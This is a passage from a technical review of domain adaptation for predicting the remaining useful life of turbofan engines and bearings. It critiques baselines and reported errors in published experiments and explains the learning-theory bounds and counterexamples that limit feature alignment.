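Suppose a sensor reads 100 on a new engine and 105 on a worn one at sea level, and the other flight conditions take it as high as 160. FD001 contains only sea-level flights, so scaling stretches the range from 100 to 105 over the whole interval from 0 to 1. In FD004 the same wear moves the scaled reading only from 0 to 0.083. A network that trained on FD004 has learned that a change of 0.083 at sea level amounts to a whole life, and on FD001 it meets changes twelve times as large. The flight settings suffer in the same way. Any tiny fluctuation in FD001's altitude channel gets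 stretched over an interval that in FD004 runs from the ground to 42,000 feet. (The team scaled the RUL values separately too, but the cap gives every set the same range, so this did no harm.)

De Oliveira da Costa and colleagues also tried a simpler method with FD004 as the source, standardising each sensor to zero mean and unit variance before training. Without adaptation, this reduced the error from 188.0 to 53.3 on FD001 and from 157.3 to 62.8 on FD003. Those reductions are 86% and 73% of the improvement that adversarial training had achieved on the same pairs.

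Adversarial training still helped on the standardised data, with errors of 32.6 on FD001 and 40.2 on FD003, although the FD003 error was lower, at 27.8, without standardising. On FD002 the negative transfer went away, with an error of 21.8 for the adapted model and 23.2 for the standardised source-only model. The plain source-only model from the first experiment still had the lowest error, 20.9, of the models that used no target labels.

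### Richer and poorer sources

After adaptation, more varied source datasets gave lower average errors. Averaged over the three targets, the error was 28.1 cycles with FD004 as the source (six operating conditions, two faults), 32.5 with FD002 (six conditions, one fault), 41.4 with FD003 (one condition, two faults) and 46.1 with FD001 (one condition, one fault). De Oliveira da Costa and colleagues conclude that adaptation works best when the source data contain the target's conditions and faults.

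The network learns which readings correspond to which RUL only from the labelled source windows. When trained on FD004, it has to predict RUL at sea level and at altitude, for both worn compressors and worn fans, so it has to learn features that track wear and do not vary with altitude. The engines in FD001 then resemble a case already covered in training.

A network trained only on FD001 does not learn to separate the effects of altitude from those of wear. In FD002, sensor readings change far more between flights than they do from wear, and the network has no labels to show which changes matter. The domain classifier cannot provide this information, because training against it only makes the features of the two datasets more similar. The network can do this by discarding everything that varies with altitude, including much of the wear signal.

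### Predictions that stay flat

With FD001 as the source and FD002 or FD004 as the target, the best solution the team found predicted a nearly constant RUL over the engine's whole life. The source-only predictions were also flat, and adaptation mainly moved them towards the mean RUL.

It is easy to calculate what a flat line is worth. If a model always predicts the same value $c$, its error is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2}$$

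where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true RUL. If the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 125, then $\mu = 62.5$ and $\sigma = 125/\sqrt{12} = 36.1$. A model that always predicts 62.5 therefore has an RMSE of about 36, and one that always predicts 0 or 125 has an RMSE of 72.

The four source-only models trained under one operating condition and tested under six had errors between 69.3 and 73.9, about what a constant prediction at one end of the range would give. After adaptation, their predictions moved towards the middle of the range and their errors fell to between 43.8 and 48.6, but a constant prediction of 62.5 would have had a lower error than any of the adapted models.

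By the same measure, six of the twelve adapted models were worse than predicting a constant. The exact threshold depends on the test engines. If a quarter of them had a true RUL at the cap and the rest were spread evenly below it, the best constant would have an RMSE of 41, and five of the twelve adapted models would still be worse. The true RUL values are public, so the best constant's RMSE can be calculated for each test set and should appear in every results table. A model that predicts 62 flights for an engine that will fail in five is no use to an airline, even if its RMSE is half that of the source-only model.

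### From short flights to long ones

Nejjar and colleagues tested transfer between short-, medium- and long-flight engines in DS03, an N-CMAPSS set in which all engines have the same type of fault. They made predictions only after the fault began, assuming that another system had detected its onset. The table gives the mean RMSE, including that of their own phase-wise method.

| Model | Short to long | Short to medium | Medium to long |
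|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 7.34 | 4.59 | 2.63 |
| Adaptive batch normalisation | 7.13 | 5.03 | 3.23 |
| MMD with several kernels | 4.76 | 4.40 | 2.64 |
| One domain classifier | 4.38 | 4.07 | 2.75 |
| One classifier per phase | 3.90 | 3.71 | 2.66 |
| Target-only | 2.17 | 3.16 | 2.17 |

The phase-wise method closed about two-thirds of the gap between the source-only and target-only models when adapting from short to long flights. It beat a single domain classifier by 0.48, but this is less than the standard deviation between runs (0.56), and the team had tuned every method's settings on this same pair. Its lead from short to medium flights is more convincing, at 0.36 with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

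No adaptation method helped in transfer from medium to long flights. Source-only error was already close to target-only error, and the small differences between most methods could easily be due to chance, but adaptive batch normalisation was clearly worse than no adaptation. From short to long flights, adaptive batch normalisation lowered the RMSE slightly but worsened the NASA score from 1.74 to 1.82 because it overestimated RUL.

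The team also measured how well each method had aligned the features. They trained a fresh classifier to tell source features from target features, and turned its error rate $\epsilon$ into a distance:

$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The distance is 2 if the classifier is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance. In adaptation from short to medium flights, the phase-wise method with hard assignment had a larger distance than both the single classifier and the soft phase-wise version. It also had the lowest error, at 3.71, compared with 4.07 for the single classifier and 3.86 for the soft version.

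The distance is calculated without using RUL, so it can be small even when the predictions are badly wrong, as in the earlier MMD example with reversed features. A low distance is therefore weak evidence that a method has adapted well, and engineers who choose the model with the lowest distance may not get the most accurate one.

The units of these errors are unclear. Nejjar and colleagues divided each engine's RUL by that engine's own maximum, so the label falls from 1 at the onset of the fault to 0 at failure, and the network's output also stays between 0 and 1. No error on that scale can exceed 1, so an RMSE of 7.34 must be on another scale, but the paper does not explain the conversion. They may have multiplied each prediction by the target engine's true lifetime after the fault, which is unknown for an engine in service. They may instead have estimated that lifetime from the flights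 already flown, which would be legitimate, or the figures may be percentages of a life. The first reading seems the most natural because they define RUL in flights, but the published numbers do not confirm it.

The scaling made the task easier. Suppose one engine lasts 60 flights after its fault begins and another lasts 30. Halfway through, both have the label 0.5, although one has 30 flights left and the other 15. The network no longer has to learn that the second engine wears twice as fast. Engines on long flights do wear faster per flight in this simulation, so scaling the labels hides the kind of conditional shift that feature alignment cannot correct.

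The target-only figures are doubtful too. The team used all the data from each domain for training. If this also applied to the target-only models, 2.17 and 3.16 are errors on engines those models had trained on. They would be too low, and the remaining gap would be smaller than it looks.

### Bearings at other speeds and loads

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation based Remaining Useful Life Prediction of Rolling Element Bearings* (2020), Liu and Gryllias tested adversarial adaptation on the XJTU-SY bearings, which were run under three conditions: 2,100 revolutions per minute under 12 kN, 2,250 under 11 kN and 2,400 under 10 kN. They trained a network on the raw vibration of one bearing and adapted it to a bearing from another condition with the same fault, a damaged outer ring. Across thirteen of their sixteen pairs, adaptation cut the average RMSE from 37.2 to 18.7 minutes, and it reduced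 the error on every one of the thirteen. They did not report a target-only model.

They also predicted the share of life left, but their conversion to minutes needs no knowledge of when the bearing will fail. If a bearing has run for a time $T$ and a share $s$ of its life is left, then

$$\text{RUL} = \frac{s}{1-s}\,T$$

An operator could do this calculation, but it magnifies early prediction errors. After 10 minutes of a 100-minute life, the true share of life remaining is 0.90 and the RUL is 90 minutes. If the network predicts 0.95, the formula gives an RUL of 190 minutes.

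The published errors on bearing 3_1 are hard to believe as they stand. The bearing's record holds 2,538 measurements taken one minute apart, so it ran for about 42 hours. Always predicting the mean remaining life would give an RMSE of 733 minutes. The published errors are about 26 minutes for an adapted network and 45 for support vector regression, an older method that, according to Liu and Gryllias, barely learned any downward trend. A model with almost no trend cannot be that accurate over 42 hours. The errors may cover only part of the record, or the unit may not be minutes. Until someone clears this up, the experiment is better evidence that adaptation helped than of how much it helped.

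Fault type seemed to matter less than one might expect. When source and target bearings had different faults, the adapted errors were between 11.5 and 20.4 minutes, no worse than when the faults were the same. Liu and Gryllias also trained on twelve bearings together and tested on one more from each condition, with errors of 6.3, 18.2 and 10.0 minutes. This was not a transfer to a new speed or load, because the twelve included four bearings from each target's own condition.

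Wen et al. (2021), in *Data-driven remaining useful life prediction based on domain adaptation*, used the PRONOSTIA bearings. They trained on five that ran at 1,800 revolutions per minute under 4,000 N. The targets were three bearings at 1,650 revolutions under 4,200 N and three at 1,500 under 5,000 N. Their results include the $R^2$ score, which has the constant prediction built in:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma^2}$$

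MSE is the mean squared error. The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the mean, and negative for anything worse.

The adapted network scored between 0.39 and 0.77 on the six bearings. The same kind of recurrent network without adaptation scored −0.06 on one bearing and between −11.8 and −108.4 on the other five. At −108.4, its RMSE was three lifetimes, although the true value lies between 0 and 1. As with the 188 cycles on the turbofans, clipping the output to the valid range would have removed most of that error, so the comparison overstates the benefit of adaptation.

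A fairer comparison is with a constant prediction, which has an RMSE of 0.29 of a life, while the adapted network's was 0.14 to 0.22. For a bearing that lasts ten hours, that is an error of 2.9 hours for the constant and 1.4 to 2.2 hours for the network. The gain is real but much more modest than it appears in the $R^2$ table.

Some newer bearing studies do not measure RUL error. Choo and colleagues matched their batches by stage of wear and improved a combined index of health-indicator quality by 0.138, or 24.1%, over existing methods on the XJTU-SY bearings and a Korean defence data set. A better health indicator should make RUL easier to predict, but the index does not measure how much easier.

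### The turbofan transfers again, in 2025

Wang and colleagues provide the best check on the 2019 results. They ran eight adaptation methods on the same twelve C-MAPSS pairs, used the same small convolutional network for every method, and averaged the errors over five runs.

The source-only error averaged 36.4 cycles, about as good as a constant prediction. Contrastive adversarial domain adaptation (CADA) had the lowest average error of the adapted models, at 21.9. It combines a domain classifier with a loss term that keeps information about the target windows in the features. Deep domain confusion, a much simpler method based on the MMD, averaged 22.9. HoMM, which matches higher-order statistics of the features, averaged 41.0 and was worse than no adaptation on eleven of the twelve pairs.

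The next table groups the twelve pairs by what differs between source and target, with four pairs in each row. All figures are average RMSEs in cycles, calculated from the two papers' results. "Adversarial" means training against a single domain classifier.

| What differs | Source-only, 2019 | Adversarial, 2019 | Source-only, 2025 | Adversarial, 2025 | CADA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 115.8 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 20.2 |
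| Faults | 39.9 | 33.6 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 24.2 |
| Both | 121.6 | 39.4 | 42.2 | 27.8 | 21.3 |

Source-only models failed mainly when operating conditions changed in the 2019 study, but in the 2025 study that change hardly mattered and the large errors came from a change of faults. For models trained on FD002 and tested on FD001, the source-only error was 164.8 cycles in the 2019 study and 16.4 in the 2025 study, on the same engines. Differences between the two networks might explain some of this, but we would expect this pattern if the newer data preparation, which Wang and colleagues took from earlier work, had already removed most of the effect of altitude and speed.

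In a 2025 study, adaptation slightly reduced accuracy on average when only the operating conditions differed. In transfer from FD001 to FD002, the source-only model beat seven of the eight adaptation methods. Wang and colleagues write that negative transfer probably occurs because the shift is so small that alignment has nothing to correct, or because the method aligns noise in the target data. When the faults differed, CADA roughly halved the error.

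The 2019 rule about rich sources did not hold up well either. CADA's average was worst with FD004 as the source (28.0) and best with FD002 (18.3). With plain adversarial training, FD003 was the worst source and the other three gave similar results. A source that contains the target's conditions and faults still seems a sensible choice, but how much it helps evidently depends on the method and the data preparation.

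The clearest benefit of adaptation was preventing huge overestimates of remaining life. In the transfer from FD003 to FD001, the source-only model's NASA score was 35,936 per engine, the score a model would get by overestimating every engine's life by 105 cycles. CADA's score was 21, equivalent to overestimating every engine's life by 31 cycles. An error of 31 cycles is far less dangerous but still much too high for planning maintenance.

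Wang and colleagues trained no target-only model, so their study cannot show whether adaptation has closed the gap with target-only training. CADA's average error of 21.9 cycles is 5.6 above the 2019 target-only average of 16.3, but that comparison is shaky. In 2025 a source-only network trained on FD001 reached 17.2 on FD002, while the 2019 network trained on FD002's own labels reached 17.8, so the 2019 results are evidently no longer the lowest errors achievable with target labels. Even against the 2019 figures, a gap remains on FD001 and FD003. The lowest error of any method from any source was 16.3 on FD001 and 18.0 on FD003, compared with 13.6 and 12.5 for the 2019 target-only models. Finding out whether a gap also remains on FD002 and FD004 would require training a modern network on their labels.

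The methods ranked differently on N-CMAPSS, where Wang and colleagues tested transfer between the sets DS01, DS02 and DS03. The average error fell from 24.0 without adaptation to 15.8 with the best method, ConsDANN, a domain-adversarial network with an added consistency term. CADA ranked sixth of the eight methods at 19.9. From DS01 to DS03, the source-only model beat all eight. From DS01 to DS02, six methods cut the error from 25.9 to between 12 and 13, while CADA and one other raised it to 29.1 and 27.5, respectively. The test sets contain only three to six engines each, so a single unusual engine could change the ranking. Even so, a method's good results on one benchmark are a poor guide to its results on another.

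*Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (2026) treats each of FD001's 100 engines as a separate domain and uses a written description of the target engine to compensate for its short record. In this test, the method predicts core speed, a sensor reading, and lowers the error when an engine has used 10%, 30% or 50% of its life. Because it does not predict RUL here, the result cannot be compared with the RUL errors above.

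### What the baselines leave unproved

In the 2019 study, the source-only and adapted models differed in more than the domain classifier. The source-only network had one fixed design and was trained to minimise squared error. For the adapted networks, the team chose the number of layers, the dropout and the learning rates separately for each pair, and minimised absolute error. Isolating the effect of adaptation would have required retraining each adapted network with the weight of the domain loss set to zero. The 2025 comparison comes much closer to this control because it uses a common network.

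The rival adaptation methods in the 2019 comparison were also at a disadvantage, because De Oliveira da Costa and colleagues gave them readings from a single flight and gave the LSTM readings from 30. Correlation alignment, one of those rival methods, still had a lower error than the LSTM on validation engines when transferred from FD003 to FD001 (26.5 against 30.6).

The most useful missing baseline would be a source-only model with inputs normalised by operating condition and outputs clipped to the range of the labels, reported alongside a constant prediction. Normalising and clipping are simple and do not need failure times from the target. Standardising alone recovered most of the adaptation gain from FD004 to FD001, and the 2025 source-only models did well wherever only the conditions differed, so adaptation might have a much smaller lead over this baseline. Adaptation would probably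 keep its lead where the faults differ.

The target data also limit the conclusions. All twelve C-MAPSS transfers use one simulated engine design, so they do not test adaptation to a new design. Zhang and colleagues add that benchmark units under the same operating conditions tend to wear at similar rates, unlike the compressors in their fleet. Nearly all these experiments adapted models to target records that ran to failure, which a fleet in service would not have.

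## What theory guarantees about error on the new machine

Researchers could measure the error in the adaptation experiments because nearly all their target machines had already failed. An operator with a new fleet has no failure times to check predictions against, so any guarantee would have to rely on the source records and unlabelled target data alone. Learning theory provides upper bounds on the target error, but these bounds contain a quantity that depends on the target's failure times, unless engineers make an assumption about the target that they cannot check.

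### Source error, distance and joint error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit. It covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a machine will fail within the next 50 hours, and the error is the share of windows that a model gets wrong. Engineers pick the model $h$ from a family $\mathcal{H}$, for example all networks of one design. For every $h$ in the family,

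$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ is the error on the source and $\varepsilon_T$ the error on the target. The distance $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares how often two models from the family disagree with each other in the two fleets, and takes the worst pair:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_S[h \neq h'] - \Pr_T[h \neq h'] \right|$$

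If two models in the family disagree on 5% of source windows and 25% of target windows, the distance is at least 0.4. The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error, $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T$, that any one model in the family reaches.

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the model with the smallest joint error.

1. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their disagreement on the target.
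2. By the definition of the distance, they disagree on the target at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time.

The bound is the sum of these terms. If the source error is 5%, half the distance is 10% and the joint error is 2%, the target error is at most 17%.

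Engineers can measure the source error on held-out source units. They can also estimate the distance without any failure times, by training a classifier to tell source windows from target windows, much as in adversarial adaptation. This estimate has two weaknesses. A trained classifier may not be the best possible one, so it can make the distance look smaller than it is, and a guarantee needs a value that is certainly large enough. The estimate also comes from a finite sample, which adds a correction:

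$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility, $m$ is the number of independent windows from each fleet and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. With one window from each of 100 engines per fleet, 95% confidence and the tiny value $v = 1$, the correction is 1.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless at this sample size even for the simplest models.

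More data of the same sort does not help with the joint error $\lambda$, because calculating it requires the error of $h^*$ on the target, and therefore target failure times. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ would hardly need to adapt a source model. In their experiments, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they treated $\lambda$ as negligible. That was reasonable because words of praise mean much the same for books and kitchenware, but the same sensor reading can mean different things on different machines.

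Even for the reviews, the bound was too loose to serve as a guarantee. With books or DVDs as the source, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of guessing. The bound still had roughly the right shape, and more distant sources gave larger errors.

### Versions for continuous predictions

RUL is a number, so a yes-or-no error rate does not quite fit. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced the distance with a *discrepancy* that works for other losses, $L$:

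$$\text{disc}(S,T) = \max_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \mathbb{E}_S[L(h,h')] - \mathbb{E}_T[L(h,h')] \right|$$

With absolute error, if two models differ by 10 flights on average over the source windows and by 25 over the target windows, the discrepancy is at least 15 flights. Write $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ for the best models in the family for each fleet, and MAE for the mean absolute error. Then

$$\text{MAE}_T(h) \le \text{MAE}_T(h_T^*) + \mathbb{E}_S|h - h_S^*| + \text{disc}(S,T) + \mathbb{E}_S|h_S^* - h_T^*|$$

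The limit is small if the family contains a good target model, $h$ is close to the best source model, the discrepancy is small, and the best models for the two fleets nearly agree. The first and last conditions involve the best target model, $h_T^*$, which nobody can find without target failure times.

The theorem requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, as absolute error does. If one prediction is 10 flights from a second, and the second is 10 flights from the truth, the first is at most 20 flights from the truth. The corresponding squared errors can be 100, 100 and 400. Since 400 is more than 100 + 100, squared error violates the inequality, and the theorem does not cover mean squared error.

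Engineers can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled windows, as they can the classical distance, but the bound then needs a correction for sampling. With labels capped at 125 cycles, 100 independent windows from each fleet and 95% confidence, one part of this correction in Mansour and colleagues' result is 111 cycles. Another part, for the flexibility of the model family, is added to that.

Corinna Cortes and Mehryar Mohri asked how much worse a source-trained model is than the one that the same algorithm would have produced from labelled target data. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, set out their results, which cover kernel regression, where predictions depend on similarity to the training examples. For any single case, the two models' losses differ by at most

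$$\mu R \sqrt{\frac{\text{disc}(\hat S,\hat T) + \mu\eta}{\beta}}$$

The constant $\mu$ caps how steeply the loss changes with the prediction, $R$ caps the size of the kernel, and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty on complicated models. The important quantity is $\eta$, the largest loss between the true source RUL and the true target RUL at the same reading. If the same reading corresponds to 1,000 hours on one fleet and 500 on the other, $\eta$ is 500 hours under absolute error. Under covariate shift, where a reading corresponds to the same RUL in both fleets, $\eta$ is zero and the bound contains only measurable quantities. But flexible models need a small $\beta$, which makes the bound loose.

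*Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) presents a later algorithm that lets the weights on the source examples vary with the model under consideration. In their experiments, it did better than an earlier method that minimised the discrepancy with fixed weights. Its guarantee depends on a set of candidate rules for the target, chosen by the engineers, and on how close the true rule is to that set, so it still relies on an untestable assumption, now about the choice of candidates. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) adds that a sharper "local" form of the discrepancy cannot be estimated in the standard setting without target labels.

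### The case for aligning features, premise by premise

Feature alignment borrows its justification from these bounds. The argument runs:

1. The regressor predicts RUL accurately from the features of source machines.
2. The features have nearly the same distribution on source and target machines.
3. Some single regressor would predict RUL accurately from these features on both fleets.
4. Therefore the source-trained regressor is accurate on the target.

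The reasoning is valid because it applies the bound to features instead of raw windows. Held-out source units can be used to test whether the regressor is accurate on the source, and a newly trained domain classifier gives a rough test of whether the source and target feature distributions match. There is no test of whether one regressor would suit both fleets, which is the condition that the joint error is small.

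Although an accurate joint model exists for the raw windows, one may not exist for the features the extractor produces, so that claim may not hold. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) points out that fixing an extractor leaves a smaller family of models to choose from. A smaller family has fewer pairs that can disagree, so the distance can only stay the same or fall. It also has fewer candidates for a good joint model, so $\lambda$ can only stay the same or rise. Training lowers the distance, which engineers can measure, but may raise $\lambda$, which they cannot, in the process.

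*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example with a single reading $x$ and two classes. On the source, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct class is 1 when $x$ is above −½. On the target, $x$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct class is 1 when $x$ is below 1½. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is right on both, so the joint error is zero.

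If the extractor adds 1 to each source reading and subtracts 1 from each target reading, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But the correct answer is now 1 for source features above ½ and for target features below ½. The two fleets therefore have opposite correct answers at every feature value, and any model must be wrong on one of them. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so a model that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target case.

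Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the average difference between the source rule and the target rule. This bound is easier to interpret because it separates the conditional shift from the choice of model family, but the target rule is still unknown.

The same failure can occur with machines. Suppose the feature is the fraction $d$ of its life that a machine has used, and $d$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both fleets. Source machines last 1,000 hours and target machines last 500. The network learns $\text{RUL} = 1000(1-d)$, which is exact for the source machines.

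| Fraction of life used | Predicted RUL (hours) | True target RUL (hours) | Overestimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A network can have perfect alignment and zero source error and still overestimate RUL on the new machine by 250 hours on average. The bound by Mansour and colleagues holds in this case. The best source model and the best target model differ by 250 hours on average and every other term is zero, so the bound is exactly 250 hours. An operator could not calculate this bound.

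In this example, alignment could even cause the wrong predictions. Suppose each window covers 30 hours. Then $d$ rises by 0.03 within a source window and by 0.06 within a target window, and the formula $30(1-d)/\text{rise}$ gives the right RUL for both fleets. The raw windows therefore allow an accurate joint model. But the rise is the same in every source window, so the network can fit the source labels without using it. A domain classifier could separate the fleets perfectly by the rise. Training against that classifier pushes the extractor to discard the rise, which is the information needed to correct the predictions.

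### Two fleets that unlabelled data cannot tell apart

A better algorithm cannot always reduce the error, because the data sometimes do not determine the remaining life. Suppose target machines wear by 0.001 per hour and the operator has followed them for 500 hours, up to a wear of 0.5. The records so far would be the same whether the machines fail at a wear of 1.0, which leaves 500 hours, or at 0.6, which leaves 100.

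Any algorithm gets the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same prediction $y$. The errors $|y - 500|$ and $|y - 100|$ add up to at least 400 hours, so at least one of them is 200 hours or more. Predicting 300 hours makes both errors exactly 200. Data from ten thousand more machines of the same age would not lower this minimum. To avoid overestimating in either case, the operator has to plan for 100 hours, which leaves 400 hours of life unused if the limit turns out to be 1.0.

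Johansson and colleagues state that target labels are not *identifiable* if two rules both fit the labelled source data, the unlabelled target data and everything engineers are willing to assume, but give different predictions on the target. They illustrate this with two variables, which we can think of as vibration and temperature. In both fleets, worn machines vibrate strongly and healthy ones vibrate little. In the source fleet, worn machines run cool and healthy ones run hot, while in the target fleet the temperatures are reversed.

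Each sensor's readings have the same distribution in both fleets, and either sensor alone perfectly separates worn from healthy source machines. An extractor that keeps only vibration classifies every target machine correctly, while one that keeps only temperature misclassifies them all. Both have zero source error and perfect alignment, so the training objective does not favor either. Covariate shift also holds, because strong vibration means wear in both fleets. Adaptation can fail because the target's combinations of readings never occur in the source.

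### Fleets with different mixes of remaining life

For feature alignment there is also a limit in the other direction, a minimum error that no method can avoid when the two fleets have different mixes of labels. Zhao and colleagues prove it for two-class labels:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. $Y$ stands for the true labels and $Z$ for the features. The result requires that one model makes the predictions for both fleets, that the true label is a fixed function of the reading, and that the label distributions differ between fleets at least as much as the feature distributions do. The limit still applies when the source and target have separate feature extractors.

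Suppose half of the source windows come from the last 50 hours of a machine's life and none of the target windows do. With perfect alignment, the formula gives a combined error of at least 15.6%. A more direct argument gives a higher minimum. If the features have the same distribution in both fleets, the model classifies the same share $q$ of windows in each fleet as coming from the last 50 hours. Its source error is at least $|0.5 - q|$ and its target error is at least $q$, so they add up to at least 50%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is not always tight. In their counterexample, the label mixes are equal, so the formula gives a minimum of zero, while the true combined error is 100%.

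The direct argument extends to RUL. With perfectly aligned features, the predictions have the same distribution in both fleets, and therefore the same mean $m$. If the mean true RUL is $\mu_S$ on the source and $\mu_T$ on the target, the mean absolute errors are at least $|m - \mu_S|$ and $|m - \mu_T|$, so

$$\text{MAE}_S + \text{MAE}_T \ge |\mu_S - \mu_T|$$

Take source engines that ran to failure, with RUL labels spread evenly from 0 to 125 cycles, and a younger target fleet with values spread evenly from 65 to 125. The means are 62.5 and 95. A network with aligned features and no source error would underestimate the target's RUL by 32.5 cycles on average. A fuller version uses the Wasserstein distance $W$ and allows for imperfect alignment:

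$$\text{MAE}_S + \text{MAE}_T \ge W(Y_S, Y_T) - W(\hat Y_S, \hat Y_T)$$

where $\hat Y$ stands for the predictions. This version does not require the label to be a fixed function of the reading. In the example with lives of 1,000 and 500 hours, the mean RUL values are 500 and 250, so the errors must add up to at least 250 hours, which is exactly what the network produced.

Predictions can be wrong even when both fleets have the same mix of RUL. In the earlier example, where the extractor swapped a machine with 100 flights left and one with 20, the RUL values are identical in both fleets, so the minimum is zero, but each prediction is 80 flights off.

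Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on three collections of digit images, each with different shares of each digit. They trained against a domain classifier on four transfers. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment does not isolate the label mix as the cause.

### Covariate shift with overlapping data

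One reply is that these examples are unfair, since real fleets often resemble each other more closely. If every reading that occurs on the target also occurs on the source, and the same reading implies the same RUL in both, the target error becomes measurable without target labels. With the density-ratio weights $w(x)$ introduced earlier, the weighted source error equals the target error on average:

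$$\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell(x)] = \sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_T[\ell(x)]$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the model's average loss at reading $x$. For example, let the mean error be 30 flights in hot weather and 10 otherwise. If hot weather makes up 10% of source windows and 50% of target windows, the source error is 12 flights, and weighting correctly gives 20 for the target.

This guarantee depends on both conditions. Covariate shift without overlap is not enough, as the example with vibration and temperature shows. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift is not enough even when combined with a small distance, or with a small joint error. For any algorithm and any amount of source data and unlabelled target data, there are cases in which the algorithm has at least an even chance of getting half or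 more of the target answers wrong.

They also prove that weighting can backfire. In an example adapted from the survey by Redko and colleagues, source readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a machine will last another 100 hours unless its reading is between 0.7 and 0.9. The only models allowed are thresholds that answer "will last" for readings below some value. The best threshold on the source is 0.7, which is wrong for 10% of the windows. Target readings all lie between 0.9 and 1, so the unweighted model answers "will fail" for every target machine. Weighting moves the threshold up to 1, and the model then answers "will last" for all of them. If target machines follow the source rule, the weighted model is always right and the unweighted model is always wrong. If they instead fail within 100 hours, the results are reversed. The training data are the same in both cases, so the choice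 of the weighted model rests on the assumption of covariate shift, which says that the source rule also holds on the target.

Overlap is also hard to achieve. A window of 24 channels over 30 flights contains 720 numbers. Suppose the noise in each is independent and normally distributed, and every target reading is higher by a tenth of a standard deviation. This difference would be hard to notice in one channel, but the weights would vary so widely that 17,000 source windows would be equivalent to about 13 equally weighted ones. Moving to a smaller set of learned features may restore the overlap. However, Johansson and colleagues show that the covariate-shift assumption can hold for the raw readings and fail for the features, because an extractor that merges different readings also mixes their RUL values in proportions that differ between fleets.

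Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed for domain adaptation grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those samples can be unlabelled target data, which fleets have plenty of.

The reply works best where the target is a subset of the source. Among the C-MAPSS transfers, FD004 to FD002 comes closest to this case, and it is the only transfer that adaptation made worse in the 2019 experiments. Adaptation may have little room to improve predictions where theory comes nearest to a guarantee.

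### Known physics of failure

Engineers usually know more about a machine than can be learned from its sensor data. In the example with two possible limits, a strength calculation or a bench test that puts the failure limit at 1.0 rules out the alternative. The RUL is then the remaining wear divided by the wear rate, $(1.0 - 0.5)/0.001 = 500$ hours, and the rate comes from the target machines' unlabelled records. The same approach works for the fleet that wears out in 500 hours instead of 1,000, provided the engineers keep the slope that feature alignment would remove.

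This lets engineers estimate an RUL that they otherwise could not, and calculate the error. If they know the limit only to within 0.05, the RUL is between 450 and 550 hours. But they also need the relation between sensor readings and wear, and a law for how wear will continue. If the wear rate doubles after 0.5, only 250 hours remain, and data that stop at 0.5 would not show the change. A physical model of gradual wear also cannot predict failure by cracking.

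Where a model's parameter values come from matters as much as its equation. The physics-based model of the airline compressors went wrong because it took its wear rate from the training units. Johansson and colleagues compare adaptation to causal inference because both often depend entirely on suitable assumptions about things nobody has observed. Physics is a good source of such assumptions, but they still need evidence of their own.

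### A few failures on the target

A few failures on target machines can reveal the wear level at which those machines fail, which unlabelled data may not determine in any amount. If the first target machine fails at a wear of 0.6, its wear limit was not 1.0. How well this result applies to other target machines depends on how similar they are. If target lifetimes have a standard deviation of 100 hours, four failures give the mean lifetime to within about 50 hours, but a prediction for one machine based on that mean would still typically be off by about 100 hours.

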